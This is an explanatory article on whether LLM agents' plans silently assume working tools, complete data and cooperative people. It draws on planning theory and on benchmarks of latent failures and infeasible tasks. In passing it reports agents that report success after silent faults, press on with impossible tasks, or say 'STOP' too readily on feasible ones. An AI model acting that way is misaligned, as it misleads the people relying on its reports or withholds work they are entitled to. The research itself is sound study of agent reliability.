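# Whether LLM agents' plans assume a cooperative environment

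## What a plan takes for granted

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. An LLM agent is an LLM working toward a goal that takes several steps. At each step the model writes a *tool call*, a request in a fixed format to other software, such as a request to search an inbox, open a file or pay an invoice. The software carries out the request and returns a result, which the model reads before writing the next call. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or that it cannot. The steps that an agent sets out make up its *plan*. Some agents write the whole plan before they start, but many write only the next step, so an observer has to piece the plan together from what they do.

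Plans depend on things outside the planner's control: working tools, complete data, access that somebody has granted, and other people who help or at least stay out of the way. An environment that provides all of these is *cooperative*, and the worry is that LLM agents plan as though every environment were cooperative.

Suppose a project manager asks an agent to move Thursday's review meeting to the following week, at an hour that suits all six people on the team, in a room with a screen. The agent plans to read the six calendars, choose a free hour, book a room, cancel the old meeting, and send new invitations. The plan works only if the calendar tool responds and returns every entry, not just the first fifty. All six people must have recorded their appointments, and in most offices at least one of them has not. The agent's account needs permission to see private entries and book rooms,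 and some rooms belong to a facilities desk that approves each request by hand. Nobody else may take the room between the agent's search and its booking, and all six people must accept the new invitation.

Automated planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, calls such conditions *preconditions*. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam et al., 2023) gives the textbook form, in which an action's preconditions describe when an agent can take it and its *effects* describe what changes when it does. In Blocksworld, the field's standard toy problem, the planner stacks blocks and may pick one up only if nothing sits on top of it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) calls a plan valid only if every action can be taken in the state where it occurs and the last state satisfies the goal.

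A program can check a Blocksworld plan against that definition because someone has written out every precondition, but nobody has done this for the office. A person who reads the agent's five steps fills in the missing conditions from common sense and accepts the plan. Valmeekam and colleagues raised this problem with earlier research in which models wrote wedding plans and menus. They argued that because nobody was going to execute those plans, human readers often accepted plausible ones that would not have worked.

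### Three claims about the same plan

Go back to the facilities desk. The plan contains a step "book a room" and not a word about approval. A critic who complains that it "assumes the booking will go through" might mean any of these:

- The plan does not state that it needs the booking to go through.
- The plan has no *contingency*, that is, no part that sets out what to do if the desk refuses.
- The booking comes back marked "pending", the agent does not notice, and it invites six people to a room it does not have.

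People often confuse what a plan states with what the agent will do if an assumption fails. An agent may write nothing about approval and still stop and ask the manager what to do when it sees that a booking is "pending". Most competent people work like that, without writing down every contingency. An agent may also open its plan with "assuming that all calendars are up to date" and then do nothing about it. Stating the assumption gives the manager a chance to object, but it does not correct an outdated calendar. Even a written contingency may go unused. If the plan is to try a second room only after a refusal, the agent will not try it while the first request is "pending".

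The claims also need different evidence. Reading a plan is enough to tell whether it states an assumption or includes a contingency, but finding out whether the agent notices a failure requires causing one and watching what the agent does. Counting the missing "ifs" in a written plan therefore doesn't show how the agent will behave when the booking stalls. Here, a *hidden assumption* is a precondition that the plan relies on but does not state, check or provide for.

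An agent that writes one step at a time produces little text in which a contingency could appear, so whether it allows for surprises depends almost entirely on whether it checks the state of its environment. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues count how often an agent inspects the current state between one change and the next. Their test environment separates calls that inspect the world from calls that change it, and a call that changes the world returns only an acknowledgment. The agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it, so they were mostly acting on their own idea of what it was.

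### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

Classical planning assumes that each action has exactly one result, while planning under nondeterminism allows several, and the agent does not control which one occurs. Nau's teaching slides, *Planning Based on Model Checking* (2012), give two examples: a gripper may drop its load, and a road may be closed. γ(*s*, *a*) is the set of states that can follow when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. The model assigns no probabilities to these states, which is useful when the probabilities are unknown. A plan becomes a *policy*, a table that gives an action for each state it covers. Following the policy from the starting state, and branching wherever an action has several possible results, produces a graph of every possible run of the plan.

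Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, used that picture to distinguish three grades of plan:

- A *weak* plan has a chance of success: at least one run reaches the goal.
- A *strong* plan reaches the goal on every run.
- A *strong cyclic* plan reaches it by trial and error. Its runs may go round in loops, but they always have a possibility of ending, and when they end they end at the goal.

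Nau illustrates the grades with a robot that has to get from location 1 to location 4. It can go through 2 and 3, but the move from 2 toward 3 sometimes lands it at location 5. A policy that covers only locations 1, 2 and 3 is weak, because a robot that ends up at 5 has no instruction and stops there. Adding the rule "from 5, go to 4" makes the policy strong. The robot can also try to move directly from 1 to 4, which sometimes leaves it at 1. A policy that repeats this move until it works is strong cyclic.

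The algorithms that find these plans work backward from the goal, and the weak and strong versions differ in one test. Let *S* be the set of states from which the planner has already found a way to the goal. The strong planner accepts an action only if all of its possible results lie in *S* (γ(*s*, *a*) ⊆ *S*). The weak planner accepts an action if at least one result does (γ(*s*, *a*) ∩ *S* ≠ ∅). The weak test also roughly describes optimistic planning in general, which takes a step if it can lead to the goal.

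In these terms, a plan that assumes a cooperative environment is a weak plan that somebody treats as a strong one. A weak plan is not wrong in itself, and it may be the best available for the meeting, because no sequence of tool calls can force six people to accept an invitation. But it is a mistake to cancel Thursday's meeting, or to tell the manager that everything is settled, as if the plan could not fail.

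Strong cyclic plans also assume that repeating an action will eventually work. *AI Planning* (Nebel and Mattmüller, 2014) gives the example of hitting a coconut until it breaks. No finite number of blows is certain to be enough, and the plan is nearly certain to reach its goal only if every possible effect of the action has a probability above zero. Planning researchers call this condition *fairness*. It is a mild form of cooperation, since the action may fail many times but not forever. An agent that keeps trying a password that an administrator revoked last week is following a strong cyclic plan in an environment that is not fair.

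A larger limitation is that a plan is strong only relative to the results that someone wrote into γ. If the model of the booking tool includes "confirmed" and "refused" but not "pending", a plan can pass the strong planner's test and still leave six people without a room.

### Why no plan can list everything

*Circumscription*, a 1980 paper by the computer scientist McCarthy, explains why a modeler can't simply write down all the results and preconditions of an action. Crossing a river in a rowboat requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. One can keep adding such conditions until the rule for using a rowboat is almost impossible to apply, and anyone could still think of another. McCarthy called this the *qualification problem*.

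He illustrates this with the old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that seats two. He imagines giving it to a dunce, who suggests walking upstream to a bridge. The puzzle mentions no bridge but does not exclude one. Once bridges are excluded, the dunce suggests a helicopter. Told the proper solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. Each objection is logically in order, but a reasoner who took all such objections seriously could never settle on a plan.

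McCarthy's remedy was a rule of conjecture. The program starts from the general premise that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, then assumes that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts it has. If no leak follows from those facts, the boat is usable. A new fact can overturn this conclusion. In ordinary deductive logic, adding premises never does that. On McCarthy's account, both people and programs have to take things for granted, and doing so is not a defect of reasoning. He added that someone solving a puzzle may treat the conjecture as settled, but someone at a real river would treat it as a hypothesis. He also noted that a program with a plan based on such a conjecture can carry it out immediately or, more cautiously, first look for further facts that might change it.

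An agent's plan is therefore at fault only when it leaves out preconditions that are likely to fail or would cause a large loss if they did. As a rough rule, a check is worth making when *p* × *L* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that the check catches a failure, *L* is the loss it would then avert, and *c* is the time and effort it takes. Checking for sea monsters is not worthwhile because *p* is too small, but messaging the one colleague who never updates her calendar easily is. Some precautions take little extra effort. For example, the agent could send the new invitations first and cancel Thursday's meeting only after people have accepted, which protects against several kinds of failure without the plan having to list them.

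The rule helps only with conditions that somebody has thought of. McCarthy made this point against colleagues who hoped to solve the problem with probabilities. He argued that people picture the normal case before they consider bridges and monsters, and usually never assign probabilities to such odd possibilities. LLMs may have an advantage here over the programs of 1980. Valmeekam and colleagues, though critical of how 2023 models planned, granted that the models had very broad knowledge of actions and what they require. But a model may still write a plan that ignores the need for approval on a room booking, even if it can say, when asked, that bookings often need it.

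### Ten steps at 95%

Small chances of failure add up, and how much they matter depends on the kind of failure. If a plan has ten steps that each work 95% of the time, and any failed step makes the whole plan fail, then the plan succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), assuming the failures are independent.

Now suppose the agent retries each failed step once. If all the faults are *transient*, like a timeout or a busy server, and the second try is independent of the first, both tries fail with probability 0.05² = 0.0025, and the plan succeeds with probability 0.9975¹⁰, about 98%. If all the faults are *persistent*, like a deleted file or a missing permission, the retry also fails, and the plan's chance of success stays at 60%. With half the faults of each kind, one retry raises it to about 77%.

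Retrying is attractive because it requires no understanding of the step. A persistent fault requires another way of doing the same thing, such as using a different room or calling instead of emailing. If every step had a second method that also worked 95% of the time, independently of the first, the plan's chance of success would return to 98%, but someone would have to know what those methods are.

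The assumption of independence matters as much as the retries. If the only thing that can go wrong is a login on which all ten steps depend, and the login works 95% of the time, the plan succeeds 95% of the time. If each step instead had its own independent 95% chance of success, the plan would succeed about 60% of the time. When the login is the only risk, one check at the start would reveal the failure before the agent had done any work. An agent that treats the ten refusals as independent failures and retries each step gains nothing.

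*DeepPlanning* (2026), a benchmark of travel and shopping tasks, measured a similar gap between the parts of a plan and the whole. Models met most of the individual requirements, but even the best produced a fully correct travel plan in only 35.0% of cases, because a single budget overrun or scheduling conflict makes the whole plan incorrect. These are planning errors, not tool failures, and there is no reason to assume they are independent, so the arithmetic above is only a rough guide to them.

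### The case for planning optimistically

None of this proves that an agent should plan for failure in advance. In the ten-step example, an agent that attempts every step meets an average of half a fault per run. If it wrote a fallback for each step, nearly all ten would go unused. An agent that watches what happens and replans after a failure does much less work, and it knows what broke when it plans the repair. *Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, a tutorial by Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux, describes conservative plans as wasteful and plans with conditional branches as very difficult to make.

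The best evidence for optimistic planning comes from the first international probabilistic planning competition, held in 2004, in which programs had to solve problems where actions had chance outcomes. Most entrants reasoned about the probabilities, but the winner, described in *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007), kept only the most probable outcome of each action and gave the resulting deterministic problem to a fast classical planner called FF. It followed FF's plan until something unexpected happened, then ran FF again from the new state. A later version was even more optimistic, because it kept all the outcomes but treated each as a separate action the planner could choose, and it did better. Although it was not an official entrant in the 2006 competition, on that competition's problems it came first in five of nine domains and never lower than second.

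FF-Replan's developers called it a strawman, hoped someone would soon beat it, and attributed its success to the fact that most competition problems did not test the real difficulty of acting under uncertainty. In Blocksworld, for example, a dropped block lands on the table and the program picks it up again. Two versions of a driving problem from 2004 show how much the program depends on being able to recover. In both, the car may get a flat tire, and only one of the two routes has spares along the way. In one version the driver can also call roadside assistance, at a penalty, and FF-Replan reached the goal in all 30 trials. In the other, the driver can't call for help, so a flat tire without a spare ends the trip. FF-Replan reached the goal in 7 of 30 trials of that version, while another entrant succeeded in all 30. One problem of each kind is thin evidence, but the comparison is unusually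 clean because almost the only difference between the two is whether help is available.

An optimistic planner can therefore look excellent when its tests rarely penalize optimism, and the same might be true of an LLM agent trained only in environments that always work.

### Where replanning comes too late

Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux worked out in 2007 when a planner that ignores chance will do worse than one that reasons about it. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) gives their conditions in plain language. There must be more than one path to the goal, the agent's choices must affect which path it gets, and there must be a dead end, a state from which the goal can't be reached, that the agent could have made less likely without giving up on the goal. Their smallest example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen, with plenty of people below who would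 put it back if asked. Climbing down alone carries a 40% chance of a broken neck. A planner that considers only the most likely outcome treats the climb as safe and chooses it because it is quicker than calling for help. Replanning after a fall can't undo the injury. An office agent is in the same position once it has sent an email, deleted a file or completed a payment.

*Silent faults* also defeat replanning, because the agent doesn't notice them. In the competition, a server sent each program the true state of the world after every action, so FF-Replan could always see when something had gone wrong. An LLM agent sees only the text its tools return. If the calendar tool returns the first fifty of eighty entries and gives no sign that it stopped early, the agent has no reason to replan. In the ten-step example with only silent faults, the agent never retries, reports success on every run,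 and is wrong on 40% of them. A contingency such as "if this fails, do that" doesn't help either, because the agent never learns that the step failed. An independent check helps, such as counting the entries another way or asking someone who would know.

The third problem is delay. Mausam and colleagues list lost opportunities among the limits of replanning, along with processing power, safety and dead ends. Replanning on Wednesday may not help if the last suitable room was booked on Tuesday. Needing permission makes delay especially likely, because a person may take a day to answer. An agent that asks at the start can do other work in the meantime, while one that discovers at step nine that it needs permission has to wait.

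### The human planning fallacy

People make plans of this kind too. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term *planning fallacy* for expecting one's own project to go as planned while knowing that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy*," asked 37 students when they would hand in their theses. The students who finished had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Even their worst-case forecasts averaged only 48.6 days. In another of their studies, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment, and 71% of their thoughts concerned plans for the work while 3% concerned what might get in the way. *Self-regulation of time* reports disagreement over whether people generally underestimate or overestimate how long tasks take. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found that models,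 however, overestimate how long their own tasks will take by a factor of four to seven, apparently because they answer with the time a human would need. Whether agents overrate their chances of success is a separate question. Their plans more closely resemble the thoughts of the students in the assignment study, because they describe in detail how the work will go and include almost nothing about what could stop it.

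## Plans checked against a model of the world

Researchers can find out what a plan assumes by running it step by step against a *world model*, a written description of how the world works. Given the current state and an action, the model predicts the next state. This method requires no live tools or other people.

Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *SIMMER*, built a world model of a kitchen. They collected recipes from two how-to websites, had the language model GPT-5.4 extract the actions and objects and draft their definitions, and corrected its work by hand. The world model has 77 actions and 262 objects, which combine in about 46,800 sensible ways. Each action has preconditions and effects. For example, the cook needs empty hands to grab something. Each object has fixed properties, a state that can change, and a location. A chicken breast, for instance, is a protein that the cook can cut,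 and it starts out raw and whole in the fridge.

Six models then wrote plans for 100 recipes. For each one, the model received the task and the full specification of the kitchen, including the preconditions of every action, and had to write the whole plan before anything happened. A program called the executor played the plan through in two phases:

1. It checked each action's preconditions against the current state, recorded any violation as an *immediate failure*, and updated the state. It also kept track of facts that no precondition mentions, such as which surfaces raw meat had touched.
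2. After the last step, it audited the final state for contaminated, uncooked or unwashed food and for appliances that were still on. Anything it found here counted as a *latent failure*, an error that blocks no step and shows only later, or never.

### The cutting board

The paper's main example is a robot that slices raw chicken on a cutting board, cooks the chicken, cuts salad vegetables on the same unwashed board, and serves the meal. No step violates a precondition (for example, the robot has its knife and the food is on the board when it cuts), so the first phase reports no errors.

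But the executor marked the board as contaminated when the raw chicken touched it, and the vegetables when they touched the board. Cooking makes the chicken safe, but the salad vegetables stay raw, so the audit finds contaminated food on the plate. The plan relied on a clean board but didn't state that assumption or include a step to check or wash the board. Washing it before cutting the vegetables would have solved the problem, but washing it afterward would not help because the bacteria are already on the vegetables. Lu and colleagues call such failures *irreversible*.

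### What the six models got wrong

The table shows how many of each model's 100 plans had each kind of fault. The last column, the number of plans whose only faults were latent, follows from the paper's other figures by subtraction.

| Model | Error-free | Immediate failure | Latent failure | Irreversible failure | Latent failure only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 74 | 56 | 24 | 13 |
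| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 | 66 | 32 | 20 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 85 | 29 | 28 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 99 | 52 | 45 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 96 | 48 | 36 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1 | 99 | 46 | 34 | 0 |

Depending on the model, between 29% and 56% of plans contained a latent failure, and at most 17% were free of errors. (The paper's discussion gives 52% as the top of the latent-failure range, but its results table gives 56% for GPT-5.4.) The paper also describes most latent failures as irreversible. That fits the results for Claude Opus 4.6, where 28 of the 29 affected plans had an irreversible failure, but not those for GPT-5.4, where 24 of 56 did.

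The last column matters most for hidden assumptions. Of the plans that violated no precondition, 13 of GPT-5.4's 26 and 17 of Gemini 3 Flash's 34 still had a latent failure. Someone who checked only whether these plans would run from start to finish would have approved all of them, including the half with latent failures.

The plans that failed immediately most often broke the rule that the cook can hold only one thing at a time, for example by having the cook grab an egg while holding a bowl. The prompt states that rule, so breaking it is a failure to track what the cook is holding rather than a hidden assumption about the world. The settings probably made such errors more common, since GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort and Llama and Qwen ran with reasoning off.

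Lu and colleagues sorted the latent failures by cause. The largest group came from states that spread by contact, as on the cutting board. In one of GPT-5.4's plans, the cook handles raw bacon and then touches the bread with unwashed hands. A second group came from preconditions that recipes leave to common sense, such as washing a dirty eggshell before cracking the egg. The rest were neglected clean-up, such as an oven left on or a fridge left open after the dish is ready. Two people who sorted the failures independently agreed fairly well (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.72). They disagreed mainly over whether to attribute a failure to a spreading state or an unstated precondition, understandably, since "the board must be clean" involves both.

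### Feedback after every step

If a model plans poorly because it can't see what its actions do, showing it the result of each action should help. Lu and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.4 with ReAct, a method in which the model repeatedly writes a short piece of reasoning, takes one action, and reads the result. The executor reported the new state after every action.

Immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98, and the share of error-free plans fell from 13% to 10%. Inner Monologue, another method that feeds results back to the model, showed a similar pattern, with 0.28 immediate and 1.91 latent failures per plan.

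Lu and colleagues give two reasons. First, the feedback contained no warning about latent failures, because cutting vegetables on a contaminated board still satisfies the action's preconditions. Second, replanning adds actions, each of which is another chance to spread contamination. For example, an agent that learns it cannot grab the bread because it is holding raw chicken might put the chicken down on the counter, which frees its hands but contaminates the counter. The first reason follows from how the executor works, while the second is plausible but harder to confirm from the totals.

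Silent faults expose the same weakness in an agent that replans only after a visible failure. Here no tool has failed and the feedback is accurate, but it doesn't cover the condition that matters.

### Whole plans and next steps

In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested planning in a much wider range of settings than a kitchen, with 4,209 cases in 22 domains, some of which include images or video. They drew the tasks from existing datasets and real traffic on a public agent platform, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make them longer and harder.

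In 1,109 cases, the model is given a request and a list of tools and writes a complete plan with every tool call in order. In another 900, it is given the record of a half-finished task, including what the tools returned, and predicts the next one, two or three calls. The remaining cases add useless tools, break a tool, or make the task impossible. A second LLM compares each answer with a reference solution and marks it incorrect if it finds any of six kinds of error, including broken constraints, faulty logic, misused tools and invented facts.

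GPT-5 did best on whole plans, with 74.5% correct, while the weakest of the 12 models managed 8.4%. To compare the two formats fairly, Sun and colleagues also ran both on the same 300 underlying samples, asking for a single next step in the step-by-step version:

| Model | Whole plan correct | Next step correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.0% | 87.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.3% | 87.0% |
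| GPT-4o | 27.7% | 73.7% |
| Mean of all 12 models | 42.3% | 76.1% |

At least the weaker models probably plan worse when they have to assume the results of their actions than when they can see them. But some of the difference may arise because a whole plan offers more chances to make a mistake than a single step does.

GPT-5's score fell to 77.7% when it had to predict two steps and to 67.3% when it had to predict three. These scores are close to what it would get if it had an independent 87.3% chance of predicting each step correctly (0.873² ≈ 0.76 and 0.873³ ≈ 0.67). At that rate, it would get only about 26% of ten-step sequences right. Yet 80% of its whole plans were judged correct, and those often run to ten steps or more, so the two scores can't be on the same scale. Part of the reason may be that the judge was told to count even a potential error as an error when scoring single steps,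 but to decide whether the plan could solve the task when scoring whole plans.

Task length also affected the models very differently. GPT-5 was correct on 78% of tasks with up to five steps and 75% of those with more than twenty, while GPT-4o fell from 36% to 4%. GPT-5's most common fault in whole plans was violating an explicit constraint, which it did in 16.4% of them.

Useless tools hurt whole plans more than single steps. Sun and colleagues added between two and ten tools that looked relevant but could not help, such as one that downloads an airline's logo when the user wants to book a flight. GPT-5's score on whole plans dropped from 77.3% to 55.4%, and its score on next steps dropped from 85.3% to 78.7%. Models apparently often assume that a tool is on the list because the task needs it.

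The whole-plan prompt tells the model to assume that all tools work perfectly and that the request can be fulfilled, so a model that writes no contingencies is following instructions. For the question of cooperative environments, this instruction matters more than any of these scores. The whole-plan results show how well models plan when told that everything will work, but they don't show whether models would assume this without being told.

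The advantage of working step by step also disappeared in a stricter test. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues described the rules of five small worlds in ordinary prose and checked every action against a formal model that the LLMs could not see. The best system solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan, but at most 40% when it acted one step at a time. An agent could always have written a full plan first and then followed it, so the environment did not cause the drop. The agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions.

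The two tests differ in who produced the earlier steps. In the *Agent Planning Benchmark*, the model continues from a history that somebody else has already checked. Miro-Lopez-Feliu's agents continued from their own earlier actions, and one impossible action ended the run. The models were also older ones without built-in reasoning, such as GPT-4o, so the 40% is weak evidence about current agents. It does show that letting an agent observe the world helps little if the agent doesn't do it.

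### When every rule is written out

All these tests measure two skills at once, knowing what an action requires and putting actions in an order that meets those requirements. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues accepted that LLMs had the first skill but thought they were very bad at the second.

One of their experiments separated the two. GPT-4 solved about a third of their Blocksworld problems under the normal rules. They then rechecked its plans while ignoring all preconditions, so that any action could happen at any time, and all *delete effects*, the facts that an action makes false, so that no step could undo the work of another. These changes make Blocksworld about as cooperative as a world can be, but about 39% of GPT-4's plans still failed to reach the goal. Hidden assumptions can't explain those failures, because the plans lacked steps that they needed even in a world without obstacles.

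That result is now out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) tested newer models on 360 new problems from eight domains of a 2023 planning competition. The models received all the rules of each domain in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems. They had one attempt at each problem and no tools, and a program checked every plan. Some problems had up to 477 blocks, whereas Valmeekam and colleagues had used three to five.

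Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 problems. The best classical planner, which had won one of the competition's tracks, solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-3.5 solved none. Several of the correct plans had more than 200 steps. The LLMs needed far more computing power than the classical planners and did much worse in some domains. In the planetary rover domain, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 problems, while the best classical planner in that domain solved 34.

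Corrêa and colleagues also replaced all the names with random strings, so that a model could not use its knowledge of what trucks or elevators do. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems, though GPT-5 fell to 152. In 2023, a similar renaming had cut GPT-4's score on Blocksworld from 210 of 600 problems to one. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it recognized four of the eight domains despite the renaming, so memory may have helped there. In the other four, it solved only seven fewer problems than with the original names.

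### Planning, or knowing what to plan for

The best models can therefore track preconditions over hundreds of steps when someone has written them all down, so a general inability to plan is unlikely to explain the cutting board.

The immediate failures in *SIMMER* are harder to explain, because the prompt there also listed the preconditions and at least 66% of every model's plans still violated one. Differences in reasoning effort probably explain much of this. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its full allowance of 65,536 reasoning tokens (a token is a word or part of one) on a single disguised problem, while the models tested in *SIMMER*'s kitchen did little or no reasoning. The kitchen also has far more kinds of objects than a competition problem. Nobody has run the same models on both tests at the same effort, so this remains a guess.

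Latent failures seem to come from something other than poor planning. GPT-5.4 had the second-fewest plans with an immediate failure but the most with a latent failure, slightly more than the much weaker Llama 3.3. When Lu and colleagues prompted GPT-5.4 only to keep track of the kitchen's state, its immediate failures fell sharply but its latent failures did not. Six models and one prompting experiment are not much evidence, but they suggest that the remaining weakness is in accounting for conditions that nobody wrote down, even ones the model knows. For example, GPT-5.4 surely knows that raw chicken contaminates a cutting board, but it doesn't reliably use that knowledge when the task is to make a salad.

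A plan's simplest unstated condition is that the things it uses exist. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gave models a household instruction and a list of the objects in the scene, and asked them to turn the instruction into formal goals for a robot. It sometimes removed a required object from the list, and sometimes replaced the whole scene with an unrelated one.

In the harder of two simulated households, GPT-4o's goals mentioned 31% of the removed objects, and 61% of the missing objects when the entire scene was wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rates, at 8% and 20%. In the other household, where the instructions described each movement more literally, GPT-4o's rates were about 10% in both cases. The invented objects tended to be ones the task usually involves. When both the soap and the washing machine were missing from a laundry scene, one model left out the soap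 but still included the washing machine in its goals.

A plan can be bad even if every object in it exists. When told to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that had none, a model turned on the shower, which a check for invented objects would not have caught. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and they wrote goals instead of sequences of actions, so the rates don't carry over to current agents. Invented objects were only a small share of the immediate failures in *SIMMER*, but its recipes never called for anything the kitchen lacked.

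### What a simulator and a judge leave out

A kitchen simulator can find only the failures that its builders thought of. The published outline of the audit includes checks for contaminated, uncooked and unwashed food and for appliances left on, but none for missing ingredients. A cake without baking powder would apparently pass, even though the paper uses that cake to explain what a latent failure is. The rules can also be too strict, since many careful cooks never wash an egg before cracking it. GPT-5.4's latent failure rate of 56% therefore depends on both its plans and the audit's choice of rules.

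The simulated kitchen is also very cooperative. The stove always lights, the chicken is always in the fridge, and nobody else is using the cutting board. A plan that relies on these conditions loses no points, because they always hold. *SIMMER* can show that models overlook the side effects of their own actions, but it doesn't test what they assume about tools and other people.

The models also had no way to express caution in their written plans. *SIMMER* accepts only a numbered list of actions, and the *Agent Planning Benchmark* requires a single sequence of tool calls. Neither format allows a contingency such as "if the desk refuses this room, try the next one", so it would be wrong to count the lack of contingencies against the models.

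An LLM judge can handle tasks for which nobody has written a world model, but it can only give an opinion on the text. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compared an LLM judge's verdicts on agents that use websites with the researchers' own. The verdicts matched on 41 of 50 single steps and 43 of 50 final results. That is good enough to compare two models that differ widely, but a judge that is wrong about 18% of steps would misjudge nearly two steps in a ten-step plan, on average.

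LLM judges also seem to be weakest where hidden assumptions matter most. In *AdaPlanBench* (2026), a test of how agents adapt their plans to constraints, LLM judges and human raters gave exactly the same score in at least 60% of cases on six of eight criteria. The two exceptions were physical plausibility and effectiveness, which both depend on facts about the world that the plan may not mention. For a step such as "book a room", a judge can check that the booking tool exists and that the date is in the right format, but it can't detect that the facilities desk must approve the booking unless it has been given that information.

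## Whether agents notice that a task cannot be done

Every recipe tested in the *SIMMER* kitchen could be made there, so refusing to plan was never the right answer. Researchers test optimism more directly by giving an agent a task it can't complete and seeing whether it stops, or by asking it to estimate its chance of success and comparing the estimate with the result.

### Removing the tools that every run used

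An *infeasible task* is one that an agent can't complete with the tools and information it has. Making one is harder than it sounds, because an agent that loses a tool may find another way. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, automated the work with a program called FeasiGen, which looks for tools that no successful run did without:

1. Three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) attempt task *i* with its fixed set of tools, *T*ᵢ. FeasiGen keeps the successful runs.
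2. For each model *j*, it lists the set of tools that the successful run used, *S*ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾.
3. It takes the tools common to all the lists: *C*ᵢ = *S*ᵢ⁽¹⁾ ∩ *S*ᵢ⁽²⁾ ∩ *S*ᵢ⁽³⁾.
4. It removes them, which leaves the agent with *T*ᵢ′ = *T*ᵢ \ *C*ᵢ.

Suppose three agents arrange the team's review meeting. Two read the calendars and the third emails everyone to ask when they are free, but all three use the room-booking and invitation tools. FeasiGen would remove the two tools that all three share and leave the calendar and email tools in place.

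The method produced 1,036 tasks meant to be infeasible from the 2,327 tasks in four public benchmarks. However, three models may all use a tool out of a shared habit, even when the task doesn't require it. Two people therefore checked a sample of 283 tasks and confirmed that 268 (94.7%) were infeasible. In eight of the other 15, a remaining tool was sufficient. For example, FeasiGen had removed a dictionary but left an encyclopedia and a search engine. In two more, the request already contained the fact that the missing tool would have looked up.

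The human check is better evidence than the construction, because the paper's counts aren't quite consistent. FeasiGen made 107 infeasible tasks from τ-bench, one of the four benchmarks, but GPT-5.5 later completed only about 32 of τ-bench's 165 tasks. FeasiGen either used a looser standard of success during construction or made several versions of some tasks.

### How often the models went ahead

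Cheng and colleagues told every model to decide, before doing anything, whether its tools were sufficient. If one was missing, the model had to reply only with the word "STOP" and the name of what was missing. The instructions also forbade it to fill the gap from its own knowledge or to improvise with unrelated tools. The *false continue rate* is the share of infeasible tasks on which the model didn't stop. Here are five of the nine models, with each figure in the first two columns averaged over the four benchmarks:

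| Model | Original tasks completed | False continue rate | False continue rate on τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% | 35.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% | 67.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% | 97.2% |

τ-bench consists of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, which take several steps. The high rates there may come from the length of the tasks. An agent can look up the customer and find the order before it reaches the step for which it has no tool.

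The models were told to check and encouraged to stop. An agent without that instruction would probably go ahead more often, but the experiment had no such condition, so it didn't measure how much more often. Using one model to plan and another to execute cut the rate of going ahead to as little as 2.6%.

A low false continue rate can also come from stopping too readily, since a model that always stopped would score a perfect 0%. The paper doesn't report how often models stopped on feasible tasks, but the two models with the lowest false continue rates also completed the fewest of the original tasks. GPT-5.5 completed fewer than Qwen3.5-9B despite being far more capable, so lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. Its low rate may partly reflect a general tendency to say "STOP" rather than an ability to recognize infeasible tasks.

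The scoring is also biased in the other direction. A reply that offers a partial answer or a workaround, without "STOP" or an equivalent phrase, counts as going ahead even if the model calls no tool. This particularly affected the largest Llama 3.1 model, which refused explicitly in only 63–76% of the runs where it called no tools, compared with 80–88% for a smaller version. Some false continues are therefore closer to a vague refusal than to a blind attempt.

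Agents used between 2.3 and 5 times as many tokens when they went ahead as when they stopped. GPT-5.5 averaged about 6,000 tokens when it went ahead and 1,300 when it stopped. The extra tokens cost little. The greater danger in real use is that the agent does something irreversible, like canceling a meeting before it finds out that it can't book a room for its replacement.

### Did the models remember the answers?

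The paper also reports that models "correctly completed" some infeasible tasks without the tools they needed. GPT-5.5 did this on 223 tasks and Qwen3.5-9B on 678. Cheng and colleagues inspected 100 such cases and found that in 91 the model had answered without calling any required tool. They suggest that the models had memorized the answers, since the tasks come from public datasets that may be in the training data. If so, ordinary scores on these benchmarks overstate what agents can do.

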